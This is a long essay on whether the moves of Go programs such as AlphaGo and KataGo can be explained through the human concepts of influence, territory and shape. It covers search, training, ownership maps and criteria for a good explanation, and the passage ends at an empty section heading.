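# Whether the moves of strong Go programs can be explained by influence, territory and shape

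## Go, its vocabulary, and how programs choose moves

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other. The game began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and tens of millions of people, most of them in East Asia, know how to play it. Over the centuries players have developed a vocabulary for explaining moves, and they rely heavily on the words territory, influence and shape.

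Computer programs have been the strongest Go players for about ten years. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, beat the program KataGo by two games to one, but he began each game with two black stones already on the board. The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026) that this head start gave him an estimated 18.5-point advantage and 99 percent chance of winning. Shin had said beforehand that nobody can currently beat such a program in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The programs give no reasons for their moves, so people who want reasons have to supply them using the game's old vocabulary.

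### The rules

Players name each point by a letter for its column and a number for its row, so the centre of a board of 9 lines by 9 is E5. If a white stone is there, the empty points directly next to it (D5, F5, E4 and E6) are its liberties; diagonal neighbours do not count. Once Black has stones on D5, F5 and E6, the white stone has one liberty left and is in atari, which means that Black threatens to play E4 and take it off the board. White can prevent this by playing E4 first. The two white stones then form a chain, which shares its liberties and can only be captured as a whole. This chain has three liberties, at D4, F4 and E3.

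Stones cannot keep running forever, so they need a way to become permanently safe. For example, six black stones on A2, B2, C2, D2, B1 and D1 form one chain around two separate empty points, A1 and C1, called eyes. The group is alive, meaning White cannot capture it even by surrounding it from outside. A white stone at A1 would have no liberties and would not capture the chain, which would still have a liberty at C1. A white stone at C1 would fail for the same reason. If the black stone at B1 were missing and White surrounded the group, its survival would depend on who played B1 first. Black could make two eyes by playing there, and White could prevent them by doing the same. Go players call such questions life and death.

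The ko rule prevents endless repetition. Sometimes a player captures a single stone with a stone that the opponent could immediately capture back, which would restore the earlier position. The rule forbids that recapture until the opponent has moved elsewhere. The opponent usually makes a threat that the player has to answer, and can recapture after the answer. A fight over one stone can therefore involve unsettled positions all over the board.

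The game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), the paper that introduced KataGo, each side scores one for every board point it occupies or surrounds. White, who moves second, also receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. If Black's stones fill the fifth column of the small board and White's fill the sixth, Black has 45 points and White has 36. With komi, White has 43.5, so Black wins by 1.5. Japanese rules count surrounded empty points and prisoners instead of stones on the board, and usually give the same winner.

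### What players mean by the words

Territory means the empty points that one side surrounds and will keep at the end of the game. Early in the game, hardly any territory is final. Surrounding territory takes the fewest stones in the corners, because two edges of the board already serve as walls.

Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, define influence as the effect of existing stones on the areas around them, and concede that nobody can measure it exactly. It comes from thickness, the strength of stones that are well connected and hard to attack. A thick wall facing the centre may surround no territory and still be valuable, because it gives its owner an advantage in every later fight nearby. Players therefore talk of trading territory for influence, or influence for territory. A saying that Baker and Fan repeat relates this trade to distance from the edge: on the fourth line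 there is influence, on the third there is territory, and on the second only defeat.

Shape is the local arrangement of stones. Good shape uses few stones to connect, make eyes and keep liberties, while bad shape uses more stones and achieves less. Sente is the initiative, and a sente move is one the opponent must answer locally, which lets the player who made it choose where to play next. A joseki is an established sequence of moves in a corner that players consider fair to both sides. Some joseki are short, but the one in Shin's second game against KataGo ran to more than 50 moves and settled a quarter of the board, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. It belongs to a family of joseki that came into use only after the programs did.

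*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) reprints a comment from the Go Teaching Ladder, a scheme in which volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. The reviewer calls a white move "bad shape" and says that White should have been "solid at c8, leaving no weaknesses or sente moves for black". White's stone defended, but it left gaps that Black could later exploit with moves White would have to answer. Comments about the whole board use different terms. Baker and Fan write of one game that White holds three corners and Black has little secure territory, while Black's influence "radiates across the entire board".

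Some of these terms are more exact than others. Tomlin and his co-authors could write rules for a computer to detect a wall (four stones of one colour in a row) or a ladder (a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board), but they did not try to write rules for influence or sente.

### From a position to a move

A modern Go program combines a neural network with a search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a particularly simple version, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its network takes in the stones on the board and the recent history of the position, and returns a probability for every legal move, including a pass, and a single number that estimates who will win. Earlier programs used two separate networks for this, the policy network and the value network, and the two outputs are now called the policy and the value.

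Neither output decides the move. The program uses both to steer a search, which consists of many short trips, called playouts, into the future of the game. A playout starts from the current position and goes down a tree of continuations. At each step the program takes the move with the highest total of two terms: the average value of what it has already found beyond that move, and a bonus that is large when the policy network favours the move and the program has seldom tried it. In KataGo, as Wu sets it out, the total is

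V + 1.1 × P × √T / (1 + N)

where V is the average value, P the probability from the policy network, N the number of playouts that have gone through this move, and T the number that have gone through all the moves available at that point. When a playout reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, the network evaluates it, and the result enters the averages of every move on the way there.

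Some made-up numbers show how the two networks can favour different moves. A value of 0 means an even game and 1 means a certain win. After 16 playouts, move A has a probability of 0.60, 12 playouts and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.10 and one playout, with a value of 0.30. The other three playouts went to other moves. The total for A is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, and for B it is 0.30 + 0.22 = 0.52, so the next playout goes to B. If B's playout had given a value of 0, its total would have been 0.22 and the next playout would have gone to A. If B's average value stays high over further playouts, B ends up with most of them.

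After the search, the program normally plays the move with the most playouts. In the example this would be B, which the policy network gave a one in ten chance. In training, however, AlphaGo Zero chose its first 30 moves partly at random, for variety. It used 1,600 playouts per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. KataGo can examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

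A large part of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from looking ahead, whatever its network has learned about shape or influence. Silver and colleagues tested the network alone by having it always play the move to which it gave the highest probability. It reached 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger side wins three games in four. With five seconds of search per move, the same program reached 5,185.

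The training goals contain no Go concepts either. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played itself. After each round of games, the training procedure adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to each move's share of the playouts in the search, and its value came closer to the game's actual result. The improved network then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated. The designers supplied the rules, a scoring method, the grid and the symmetries of the board. Wu's KataGo follows the same loop from random play, with some game-specific inputs added. It is also trained to predict the final margin in points and which side will own each point on the board. Wu argues that these extra targets help because a win or loss alone does not show which part of the board decided the game.

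### What the player sees

KataGo runs from a command line, so most people use it through a graphical program such as KaTrain. KaTrain marks a handful of candidate moves in a given position. Each is shown with a win rate (the estimated chance of winning), a score lead (the estimated final margin) and the number of playouts used to evaluate it. When the player hovers over a candidate, KaTrain plays out the principal variation, which is the continuation KataGo predicts for both sides.

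A move the program has barely examined can show a higher win rate than the one it would play. The graph of the win rate over the game shows a slightly different quantity. In *Some Qestions about KataGo and Lizzie*, lightvector (David Wu's online name) explains that the graph presumably averages over all the moves the search tried, weighted by visits, and so tends to look a little worse for the side to move.

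According to Docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, the record that KataGo returns for each candidate contains items such as the move, its visits, its win rate and its score lead, but no explanation in words. The terms influence and territory do appear in the names of some deliberately weakened opponents. KaTrain's *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs* lists an "Influential Style" that mostly considers moves on the fourth line and above, and a "Territory Style" that leans towards the first three. These styles roughly apply the saying about lines. Both play at about 7 kyu, a middling amateur rank far below the strength of the network they draw on.

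### From AlphaGo to KataGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on even terms. It defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. Although it had learned from human games, move 37 of its second game against Lee looked like a mistake to a commentator, according to the Czech magazine SMARTmania. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

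In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 to 11. DeepMind used hardware that few others could afford. Wu's KataGo later overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of the method, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

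KataGo is open source, and its estimate of the margin in points has helped make it a standard training tool, as International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports. Volunteers have trained it further since November 2020. By September 2026, they had contributed more than 106 million training games, according to KataGo's website. In August 2026, the project began moving its self-play to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. "KataGo" therefore refers to a long series of networks, and what researchers find inside one may not hold for the next.

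### A claim of rediscovery

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that during training the program advanced from random moves to a "sophisticated understanding of Go concepts", including sente, shape, influence and territory, "all discovered from first principles". If they are right, these human terms describe features of the game itself that any strong enough player will discover.

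The support for the claim is uneven. For joseki there are counts: the paper records when each of five familiar corner sequences first appeared in self-play, how often it occurred, and which new variations the program later came to prefer. For shape, influence and territory there are example games and descriptions of them. After three hours, the paper reports, play was greedy for captures, much like a human beginner's. At 19 hours it showed the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory, and at 70 hours it was balanced and complicated. (Ladders, which people learn early, came surprisingly late.)

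This was the authors' interpretation of the games, and they measured none of it. They didn't define influence in a way that someone else could apply to the same moves, or check whether another reader would see the same things. Their interpretation may well be right, since Fan Hui was one of the authors and can recognize influence in a game. But influence can appear to matter in a game even if the program used nothing like it to choose its moves.

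The same paper also reports a result that points the other way. It describes a second network, identical in design but trained on human games. This network predicted 60.4 percent of the expert moves in a test set, more than the self-taught network did, yet the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training. The paper takes this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". But a program can share people's concepts and apply them better. It can also play moves that people later describe in familiar words, although nothing corresponding to those words helped produce them. When a strong player says that KataGo chose a move because it builds influence, takes territory or makes good shape, which of these is happening?

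## What counts as an explanation of a Go move

A person who asks "why this move?" may want to know why the move is good, why the program chose it, or how a player could find such moves unaided. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. Two people who disagree about whether influence explains a KataGo move may be answering different questions.

### Three questions in one

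*The Game Is Not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) describes an imaginary program called OmegaGo, which is a table of every legal position on the full board, about 2 × 10^170 of them, with one perfect move for each. To play, the program looks up the position and returns the move. Nobody could build it, since the table would need about 10^173 bits and the observable universe has only some 10^80 particles. The complete and exact explanation of why OmegaGo chose a move is that the table lists that move for that position. But this doesn't explain why the move is good, and it wouldn't help a student in the next position.

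Real games show the same gap. In *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, Park (2022) returns to a position from a game between AlphaGo and Fan Hui, which he and three co-authors had studied earlier. AlphaGo played Black, and this early version still had separate policy and value networks. The policy network assigned a probability of 60 percent to one move, 35 percent to an invasion of White's lower right corner, and less than 1 percent to any other move. Park and his co-authors thought that most players would choose the 60 percent move without much reflection. It secures ample territory and threatens to capture two white stones in a ladder, so White has to answer and Black keeps sente. The invasion destroys White's territory in the corner, but it doesn't endanger White's group and leaves Black open to a counterattack.

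The value network nevertheless rated the invasion highest, at 54, with many other moves at 50. It apparently gave the policy network's top move a very low value. AlphaGo invaded, and Fan Hui replied with the counterattack that made the invasion look risky.

Territory and sente were sensible reasons for a move that AlphaGo did not play. The value of 54 partly explains AlphaGo's choice, because moves with high values get more playouts. It doesn't explain why the invasion is good or help a player recognize the next such invasion.

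Advice for finding moves can also be useful without being strictly true. In *On AI vs human thinking*, a thread on a players' forum, jlt, Novack and Kirby discuss how far a player can trust Go theory. Novack calls most of it a collection of useful, slightly wrong shortcuts, because its answers are local and the game depends on the whole board. He points out that a player could choose a correct joseki in each of the four corners and still have a hopelessly lost position, because the four results don't work together.

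### Five tests

An account of a move can fail in several ways, and it helps to check for each of them separately.

1. Truth. The account is true of the position. If a commentator says that a move makes a group safe, the group has to be safe afterwards.
2. Contrast. The account tells the move from its rivals. A reason that applies equally well to another move cannot explain a preference between the two.
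3. Transfer. The account holds in similar positions, and it fails where the move fails. If someone removes the feature that supposedly made the move good, the move should stop being good.
4. Faithfulness. The account names what in fact produced the program's choice, and not only a reason why the move is good.
5. Use. A person can apply the account to find or judge a move without running the program.

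Truth, contrast and transfer concern the game. Faithfulness also matters when a commentator says that KataGo played a move "because" it builds influence, but not when the commentator claims only that the move is good.

The reason for a Go move can depend on which alternative the questioner has in mind. Philosophers call an explanation contrastive when it says why one thing happened rather than a named alternative. Sometimes there may be no reason simple enough for people to understand. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen observe that strong players often make good moves throughout a game, while the program's moves are each just a little better. If the difference comes from a complicated judgement of the whole board, they write, there may be nothing for a human to infer from it.

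Explanations based on influence are especially hard to transfer from one game to another. DeepMind (2017), commenting on AlphaGo's games, wrote that the value of influence "depends entirely on context" and that AlphaGo gives it up freely when the opponent can blunt it. A commentator who explains a move by influence therefore also needs to explain when influence is worth having. Otherwise, the commentator could cite influence to praise a wall in one game and still excuse the lack of one in the next. Researchers who study explanations written by language models have started to score those explanations on how well they generalise to other cases.

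How useful an explanation is depends on who receives it. Park proposes treating explanation in practice as a three-place relation, in which x explains y to z. A graph of win rates may explain a move to one person but not to another, and Park can even imagine one program explaining a sacrifice to another program. Whether players who study with programs improve is a separate question that requires evidence about players.

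Some researchers want claims about the game, too, to have firmer support than a commentator's judgement. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) ask for verifiable knowledge from a value network rather than "specious intuitive analysis".

### One move, four accounts

The corner group that illustrated life and death is small enough for a reader to check every claim about it. Black has stones on A2, B2, C2, D2 and D1, White's surrounding stones are safe, and Black plays B1 to live.

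Suppose that the only other valuable move is at R17, on the far side of the board, where playing first changes the final margin by ten points. A program examines the position with 1,000 playouts, giving 940 to B1 and 45 to R17. It estimates that Black would lead by 3 points after B1 and trail by 3 after R17. (These numbers are invented.) Four people explain Black's move. The first calls it good shape, and the second says it builds influence. The third points out that if Black plays R17, White plays B1 and the corner dies. The fourth reads out the search statistics.

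| Account of B1 | Truth | Contrast | Transfer | Faithfulness | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good shape | Yes, once spelled out | Against A1 and C1, not against R17 | Yes, once spelled out | Unknown | Yes, once spelled out |
| Builds influence | No | No | No | Unknown | No |
| Sequence after R17 | Yes | Against R17 only | Only where the same moves work | Yes, if the search relied on it | Yes, in this position |
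| Search statistics | As an estimate | Ranks the moves without a reason | No | Yes, for the last step | Gives the move, not a way to find it |

"Good shape" explains almost nothing until the speaker adds that B1 is the middle of three empty points in a row, and that a stone there divides the space into two eyes. Anyone can check that explanation. It rules out A1 and C1, since a stone on either would leave Black with a single eye. It also applies correctly to other positions. If the enclosed space had four points in a row, Black could make two eyes even after White moved first, so Black wouldn't need to add a stone and the explanation would no longer give a reason to. But the shape of the corner can't settle the choice between B1 and R17.

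"Builds influence" is false here because White's safe stones surround the group, and a second eye gives Black no way to affect anything outside. A player looking for influence would probably prefer the open side around R17, and would lose points by playing there. Even so, an outside observer could not rule out that the program chose B1 using some internal quantity that resembles influence. If it did, "builds influence" would accurately describe how the program chose the move, despite being false about the position.

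Together with a count of the points at stake, the sequence explains exactly why Black should not play R17. If White plays B1, Black can still try A1, but White then plays C1 and captures six stones. The corner covers eight points, from A1 to D2, which are all Black's if the group lives and all White's if it dies. B1 therefore decides 16 points of the margin, compared with ten at R17, and Black finishes six points better by playing B1 and letting White have R17. If R17 were worth 20 points, the same sequence would still kill the group, but Black should play R17 and let it die.

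A person can check in the search tree whether this account is also faithful. With 45 playouts on R17, the program could well have examined White's reply at B1 and found it strong. A single playout would have ended at R17 itself, with the value network's estimate of the position, so the program could not have examined the reply. The low estimate might still have been correct.

The search statistics are faithful in that the program does play the move with the most playouts, but they don't explain why the network's estimates favoured that move. A good teacher would probably combine the accounts and say that B1 makes the second eye and is worth 16 points, while R17 is worth only 10. This explanation passes every other test, but the teacher has no evidence that it is faithful.

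### When "good shape" only means that it worked

An old suspicion is that players use words like "shape" to praise a move rather than explain it. If a player says that B1 is good because it is good shape, and then defines good shape as shape that works, the explanation is circular and gives no reason why B1 works.

A commentator can also use influence to explain any evaluation the program gives, because nobody can measure influence exactly. The commentator can say that a wall had enough influence if the program rates it highly, and too little if the program rates it poorly.

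Elsewhere in the forum thread, in a discussion with Fairbairn and Spight, Kirby points out that readers who already know the program's answer will accept reasons that would not otherwise persuade anyone, such as that Black is good because he "gets sufficient influence here", because there must be some reason for the move. Spight replies that people's explanations of their own decisions, especially intuitive ones, also usually come after the fact. This is a fair defence of commentators against the charge of being unusually bad, but it doesn't make their explanations more reliable. If Spight is right, players' explanations of their own moves are also less reliable than they seem.

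A better reply to the charge of circularity is that a concept can explain a move if people can apply it before they know the result. The usual standards for shape (connection, eyes and liberties) meet this condition, at least in simple cases. A player can count the liberties of a chain, or see that a space has three points in a row, without knowing who will win or what a program recommends.

Spight gives an example in which the concept worked better than the program's search. In a position that another member had posted, the program LeelaElf overlooked a strong black descent, a move that extends a stone straight towards the edge. In a known textbook corner position, a similar descent works because White runs short of liberties and so cannot make an otherwise natural reply. Spight argues that someone who had seen only the textbook position could find the move in the new one, and that doing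 so takes only shallow local reading. This is only one position, though, and Spight knew the answer when he chose it. It also concerns a local fight that a few moves settle, whereas claims about influence can seldom be tested so quickly.

Concepts that people can apply in advance can still be wrong, as programmers learned before neural networks became dominant. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe how GnuGo chose moves partly from a database of useful patterns and used a formula that treated influence like a force field around groups of stones. The patterns and the formula were not circular, because the computer applied them before the winner was known. Whenever GnuGo made a tactical mistake, its developers added a pattern to prevent it. As the patterns multiplied, they interacted in unforeseen ways that could make the program weaker.

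### A teacher who does not speak

If a reason is worth more when it comes before the answer, students should look for one before they consult a program, as Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2022) recommend in *Advancing Human Understanding with Deep Learning Go AI Engines*. They compare a Go program with a teacher who can only point and gesture. To learn from a teacher, they argue, the teacher must know more than the student, the teacher must be able to explain, and the student must be able to understand. A strong program meets the first condition but not the second. A human teacher can also guess what a student is thinking and start from what the student already knows, which the program doesn't do.

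Their remedy is to have the student work like a scientist. Before looking at the program's output, the student writes down hypotheses about why the game was lost, whether the plan was mistaken, and whether another move would have done better. They count a plan as a kind of explanation because it gives individual moves a meaning, and the opponent or the program can then try to refute it. This answers Kirby's worry rather well, since the student commits to a reason before learning which move needs explaining.

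However, this method can show only that a move is bad, not that the reason given for it is wrong. A student who plays B1 in the corner "for influence" will see that the program rates the move highly, and may conclude that influence was the reason. To catch the error, the student has to change the position, for instance by widening the enclosed space to four points, and check what the program plays then. Programs are very good for this because they can evaluate as many altered positions as the student sets up.

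Park calls the logic of such guesses abduction. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced this idea in the late 19th century to describe reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Many philosophers equate abduction with inference to the best explanation, but Park prefers to say that abduction produces hypotheses and inference to the best explanation evaluates them. He suggests that AlphaGo's two networks divided the work in the same way. The policy network proposed a few candidate moves, and the value network evaluated them. People could in principle follow this division. DeepMind merged the two networks into one in AlphaGo Zero, which seemed to make the program stronger and harder to explain.

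Park himself argues against much of this suspicion, saying that a single network can still do both jobs. But he thinks there may be a little truth in it, because merging the networks slightly lowered accuracy in predicting moves, even as it raised AlphaGo's strength by around 600 Elo. He suggests that anyone who wants explainable programs should seriously consider separating the networks again.

This last step is weak. AlphaGo Zero's network still returns a policy and a value, and an observer can compare them as Park and his co-authors did for the game with Fan Hui. Predicting moves slightly less accurately does not mean explaining them less well. The analogy is also strained at the start, because a candidate move is not a hypothesis. Abduction better describes what a person reviewing the game does. To explain AlphaGo's puzzling invasion, a reviewer might hypothesize that the corner was worth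 more than the ladder, and would then need to check this.

### The tree of variations

A sceptic could hold that all such guesses are second best, and that only the tree of variations behind a move really explains it. The argument goes like this:

1. A move is good if, with best play by both sides afterwards, it leads to at least as good a result as any other move.
2. Go has no chance and no hidden information, and because the rules forbid repeating a position, every game is finite. The tree of possible continuations therefore fixes the result.
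3. A full explanation leaves out nothing that could change the verdict.
4. Shape, influence and similar concepts always leave something out. A single stone far away can make a ladder fail while the stones around its starting point stay the same.
5. So only the tree explains a move in full.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen accept something close to the second premise when they write that the ultimate truth about Go exists in the complete game tree, but they don't draw the conclusion. The argument is stronger than it may look, because a proof that a move wins needs only one good answer to each possible reply by the opponent, rather than the whole tree. If both sides had ten moves to choose from at each turn, four further moves would produce 10,000 continuations, but a proof that Black wins could use only 100 of them.

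Even so, the proofs are out of reach for almost every position people care about. Researchers have solved Go only on boards of up to 30 points. No existing program chooses its moves by searching the complete tree, so that tree cannot explain the program's choice. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen remark that a perfect network would give only win rates of 0, 50 or 100 percent, and that any other number reflects uncertainty about the result. Even the part of the tree that a program does search is too large for a person to read. Pálsson (2024) notes in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* that such programs often explore millions of possibilities, and that their decisions become harder to understand as the systems grow more complex.

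The third premise is the most open to objection. The tree below B1 proves that Black's corner lives on this board, but not that the same move would save the same group on another board. The rule about the middle of three points holds whatever stones are elsewhere, provided that White's surrounding stones are safe. A person who had memorized a thousand trees without noticing the rule would have missed something true about Go. The rule replaces a great many trees with one sentence, at least for the question of whether the group lives.

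To explain a move, a compression has to be quick to apply as well as short to state. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen ask how small a program could be and still give the same perfect moves as OmegaGo's table. It could be tiny, because a few lines of code can search every continuation and pick the best, given an absurd amount of time. These lines compress the table without loss, but they don't explain any of its moves to anyone.

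Teaching depends on such compressions. As Egri-Nagy and Törmänen say in their later paper, people can't memorize all the good moves, because there are too many and they depend on the surrounding stones, so students have to learn concepts and patterns that apply in different positions. The network of Leela Zero, another strong program, took up about 90 megabytes when they wrote, compared with more than 10^169 for OmegaGo's table, so Go knowledge certainly compresses if some errors are acceptable. But a person can't learn 90 megabytes of numbers, and it's an open question whether the same knowledge has a form that a person could learn. If it does, that form may include concepts that no player has named yet.

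### A queen that comes out early

A short description can predict a program's moves even if nothing inside the program corresponds to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known example in *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of a chess program had complained to him about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained no statement, even a rough one, that the queen should come out early. The habit emerged from many other computations that the programmers had written for other purposes.

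Dennett meant the example as a challenge to the view, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that every belief corresponds to an explicit representation inside the believer. The example applies to Go with little change. "KataGo values influence in the opening" could be true of KataGo's play, and could help an opponent predict it, even if nothing in the network represented influence. KaTrain's "Influential Style" is different because programmers wrote its preference for high moves explicitly into the code.

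Whether the remark about the queen is faithful depends on what the speaker claims. It accurately describes a habit, since the habit is a product of the program's computations. But it doesn't identify what caused a particular queen move, which was some combination of evaluation and search that the remark doesn't mention. A record of games, however long, can only establish the habit. To say more than "KataGo plays as if it valued influence", a commentator has to find something inside the network that tracks influence, change it, and see whether the moves change too.

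### Knowing everything the program knows

People who work on AI safety have discussed a far more ambitious goal: to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Someone who achieved this could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to a strange strategy, such as an opponent copying each of its moves on the opposite side of the board. They could also write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's weights. They would have to keep their understanding current, because a better program may appear next year.

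It isn't clear whether the moves of a strong Go program can be explained by influence, territory and shape, or what such an explanation would mean. Part of a network's skill may be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with weights that have no shorter description and no justification except that they predict the winner. A person who knew all the weights would have a copy of the network but might still not understand it. Someone might also object that a network knows nothing and has only been adjusted by millions of games. On that view, trying to explain its moves with these concepts is confused.

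A looser version requires a system that can answer any question about what the program has learned, one question at a time. Such a system might explain little. Chess players, for example, already have tables that give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, but they may understand these endings no better for it. The more demanding version requires a reason for any move a person asks about, in terms that the person can follow, and the reasons for different moves would have to be consistent. An explainer who calls a wall valuable in one game and worthless in the next would have to say what differed between the two positions.

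## Territory

Territory is the easiest of the three concepts to check, because it is part of the score. Players who disagree about who owns a point can settle the question by playing the game out, while a disagreement about whether a wall was valuable can last for years.

### Secure points and frameworks

The empty points a side surrounds count as territory only if it will keep them. A practical test is to let the opponent move first. If White moves first and Black can hold the points by answering correctly, they are secure. White may still play inside, but Black can stop the invading stones from making two eyes. If Black needs one more move to hold the points, they aren't territory yet.

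A few points meet a much stricter standard. In 1976 David Benson published an algorithm that finds groups the opponent cannot capture even by playing any number of moves in a row. The corner group with eyes at A1 and C1 is one such group, so Black could pass for the rest of the game and still own both points.

The framework, or *moyo* in Japanese, is at the other extreme. It is a large region that one side's stones surround in large part, but the opponent could still live inside it or at least reduce it from outside. Its owner seldom expects to keep all of it, and often hopes to profit by attacking invading stones. Beginners tend to count frameworks as territory and are then surprised by the final score.

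A program has to take account of territory in some form, even if its designers didn't code the concept in. Training rewards it for winning, and the side that owns more of the board after komi wins. Late in a game, a network could hardly predict the winner well without tracking which side owns each area. There is no equally direct argument for influence or shape, because neither is part of the rules.

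### A forecast for every point

KataGo's training makes the connection to territory explicit, because the network also learns to predict who will own each point. Wu describes the output as one number per point, from 1 (the player to move will own it) to −1 (the opponent will). This ownership map is a little broader than territory in the players' sense, because it includes points with stones on them, which KataGo's scoring rules also count.

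A value of 0.3 for Black means a 65 percent chance that Black ends up with the point and a 35 percent chance that White does. If ten points on the side of the board all have this value, Black will own 6.5 of them on average and White 3.5. Together they add three points to Black's expected margin, whereas ten secure points would add ten.

*Predicted ownership heatmaps*, which Wu posted as lightvector, shows an early network's predictions of who would own each point after common corner openings. A black stone on the 4-4 point, where two fourth lines cross, had a much weaker hold on the corner than a stone on the 3-3 or 3-4 point. Two stones enclosing the corner held it less firmly when the same formation was further from the edge. Some points near Black's stones leaned towards White. With a black stone on a 3-4 point, for instance, E17 leaned towards White because the network favoured a white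 approach there and White would probably keep that stone.

Dave Sigaty, another member of the forum, found it odd that the map for the 4-4 stone gave White a better chance of owning C17, the 3-3 point, than B18, which is deeper in the corner. lightvector explained that White invades at C17 and seldom gives up that stone, while Black still gets B18 in some of the resulting sequences. The map therefore reflects the expected fight over the corner, which a count of the points Black has surrounded so far would leave out.

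Expected ownership also puts secure territory and frameworks on one scale. Ten secure points are worth 10, and a framework of 40 points at 0.3 each is worth 12, so a program trained to win has no general reason to choose the secure points. Players nevertheless often say that programs favor territory more than people do. In *Hare matches tortoise*, a thread on a players' forum, one member explains a program's evaluation partly by saying that "AI prefers cash to potential" (cash meaning territory in hand). The remark makes more sense as a claim that people overvalue frameworks, putting each point at 0.4 or 0.5 where the program puts it at 0.2. To explain a particular move, a commentator would need to say why this framework is worth so little. The forum member begins to do this by adding that Black had already committed heavily to potential elsewhere.

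### From points to a score

In principle, the score is the sum of the map, adjusted for komi. Asked about this on a forum, lightvector replied that the sum would give an estimate but not necessarily a good one, because small errors at single points can accumulate. An error of 0.02 in the same direction at each of the 361 points would add up to about seven points, almost as much as komi.

KataGo's network therefore predicts the score separately, giving a probability to every possible final margin. Training penalises these predictions in two ways. The first penalty depends only on the probability given to the exact result, while the second depends on how far the predicted margins were from it. If Black wins by 5 points, a network that leaned towards 7 and one that leaned towards 40 could receive the same first penalty, but the second would be much heavier for the one that leaned towards 40.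 The score lead that players see is based on the average margin these probabilities imply, combined over the positions in the search.

To measure how much these targets help, Wu ran shorter training runs of about two days, each leaving out one of six techniques. Removing the ownership and score targets weakened the program most. It reached a rating of 1,139, compared with 1,329 for the full version, a gap at which the weaker side loses about three games in four. It needed about 1.65 times as much training as the full version to reach that rating. The targets still helped at the end of the runs, when the programs played about as well as human professionals and must already have evaluated positions quite well.

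So training a network to predict territory and score helps it learn to play. But Wu removed both targets at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from predicting ownership. It also doesn't show whether a trained KataGo uses the ownership map to choose a move.

Strictly speaking, KataGo does not use its predictions of territory to choose moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which describes ways to defeat KataGo, explains that the ownership output, which predicts who will control each point at the end of the game, only speeds up training and is not used during play. Removing that output from a trained network would not change how KataGo plays.

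The information behind the map may still affect the network's estimate of who will win. In the largest network that Wu describes, the part that evaluates the position uses 48 numbers for each point of the board. The network computes a point's ownership from a weighted sum of that point's numbers, and its win estimate starts from averages of the same numbers over the whole board. The network could therefore easily base its win estimate on something close to total ownership, although its structure alone doesn't prove that it does.

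Benson's strict kind of territory has a more direct role. KataGo's input includes a map of the provably safe areas, and after a certain number of consecutive passes the program may not play inside them. "Because it was secure territory" can therefore be a completely faithful explanation of why KataGo passed at the very end instead of playing in such an area, though it describes a rule that a programmer wrote.

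### Territory without being told

KataGo is trained to predict ownership, so its maps can't show that a network would learn territory unaided. Wu had found better evidence before he built KataGo. In late 2017 he trained a small network to predict only the next moves of human players, not the winner or the score. The network had 16 internal maps of the board, and it could use their averages to adjust its choice of moves everywhere. Wu could interpret most of the maps when he looked at pictures of them. One was active in regions that the player to move controlled, and another in regions that the opponent controlled. In a similar network, one map looked like a rough sketch of territory and correctly showed a surrounded white group as dead.

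Wu guessed that the network used the territory maps to estimate who was ahead, which would help it predict moves because people take more risks when they are behind. His evidence for this was a set of pictures. He also found that the network predicted moves less well when he removed the whole structure of 16 maps, but that structure included detectors for ko fights and urgent moves too. He did not test how changing only the territory maps affected the predicted moves.

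Human players think about territory, so a network that predicts human moves could pick up the concept from them. Leela Zero is a cleaner case, because its training used neither human games nor ownership targets. Wu considers it almost certain that Leela Zero's network computes something closely correlated with territory, perhaps adjusted for how certain each area is. Researchers who examined the network proposed testing this by setting up finished positions in which moving a few stones changes the winner, and tracing how the network's evaluation changes. They had not yet run this test, but they found that the last steps of the value calculation use checkerboard patterns, taking evidence for one player from one set of points and evidence for the other from a set shifted by one column. These patterns do not look like a map of territory, although the network could have computed one earlier.

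### Moves that give points away

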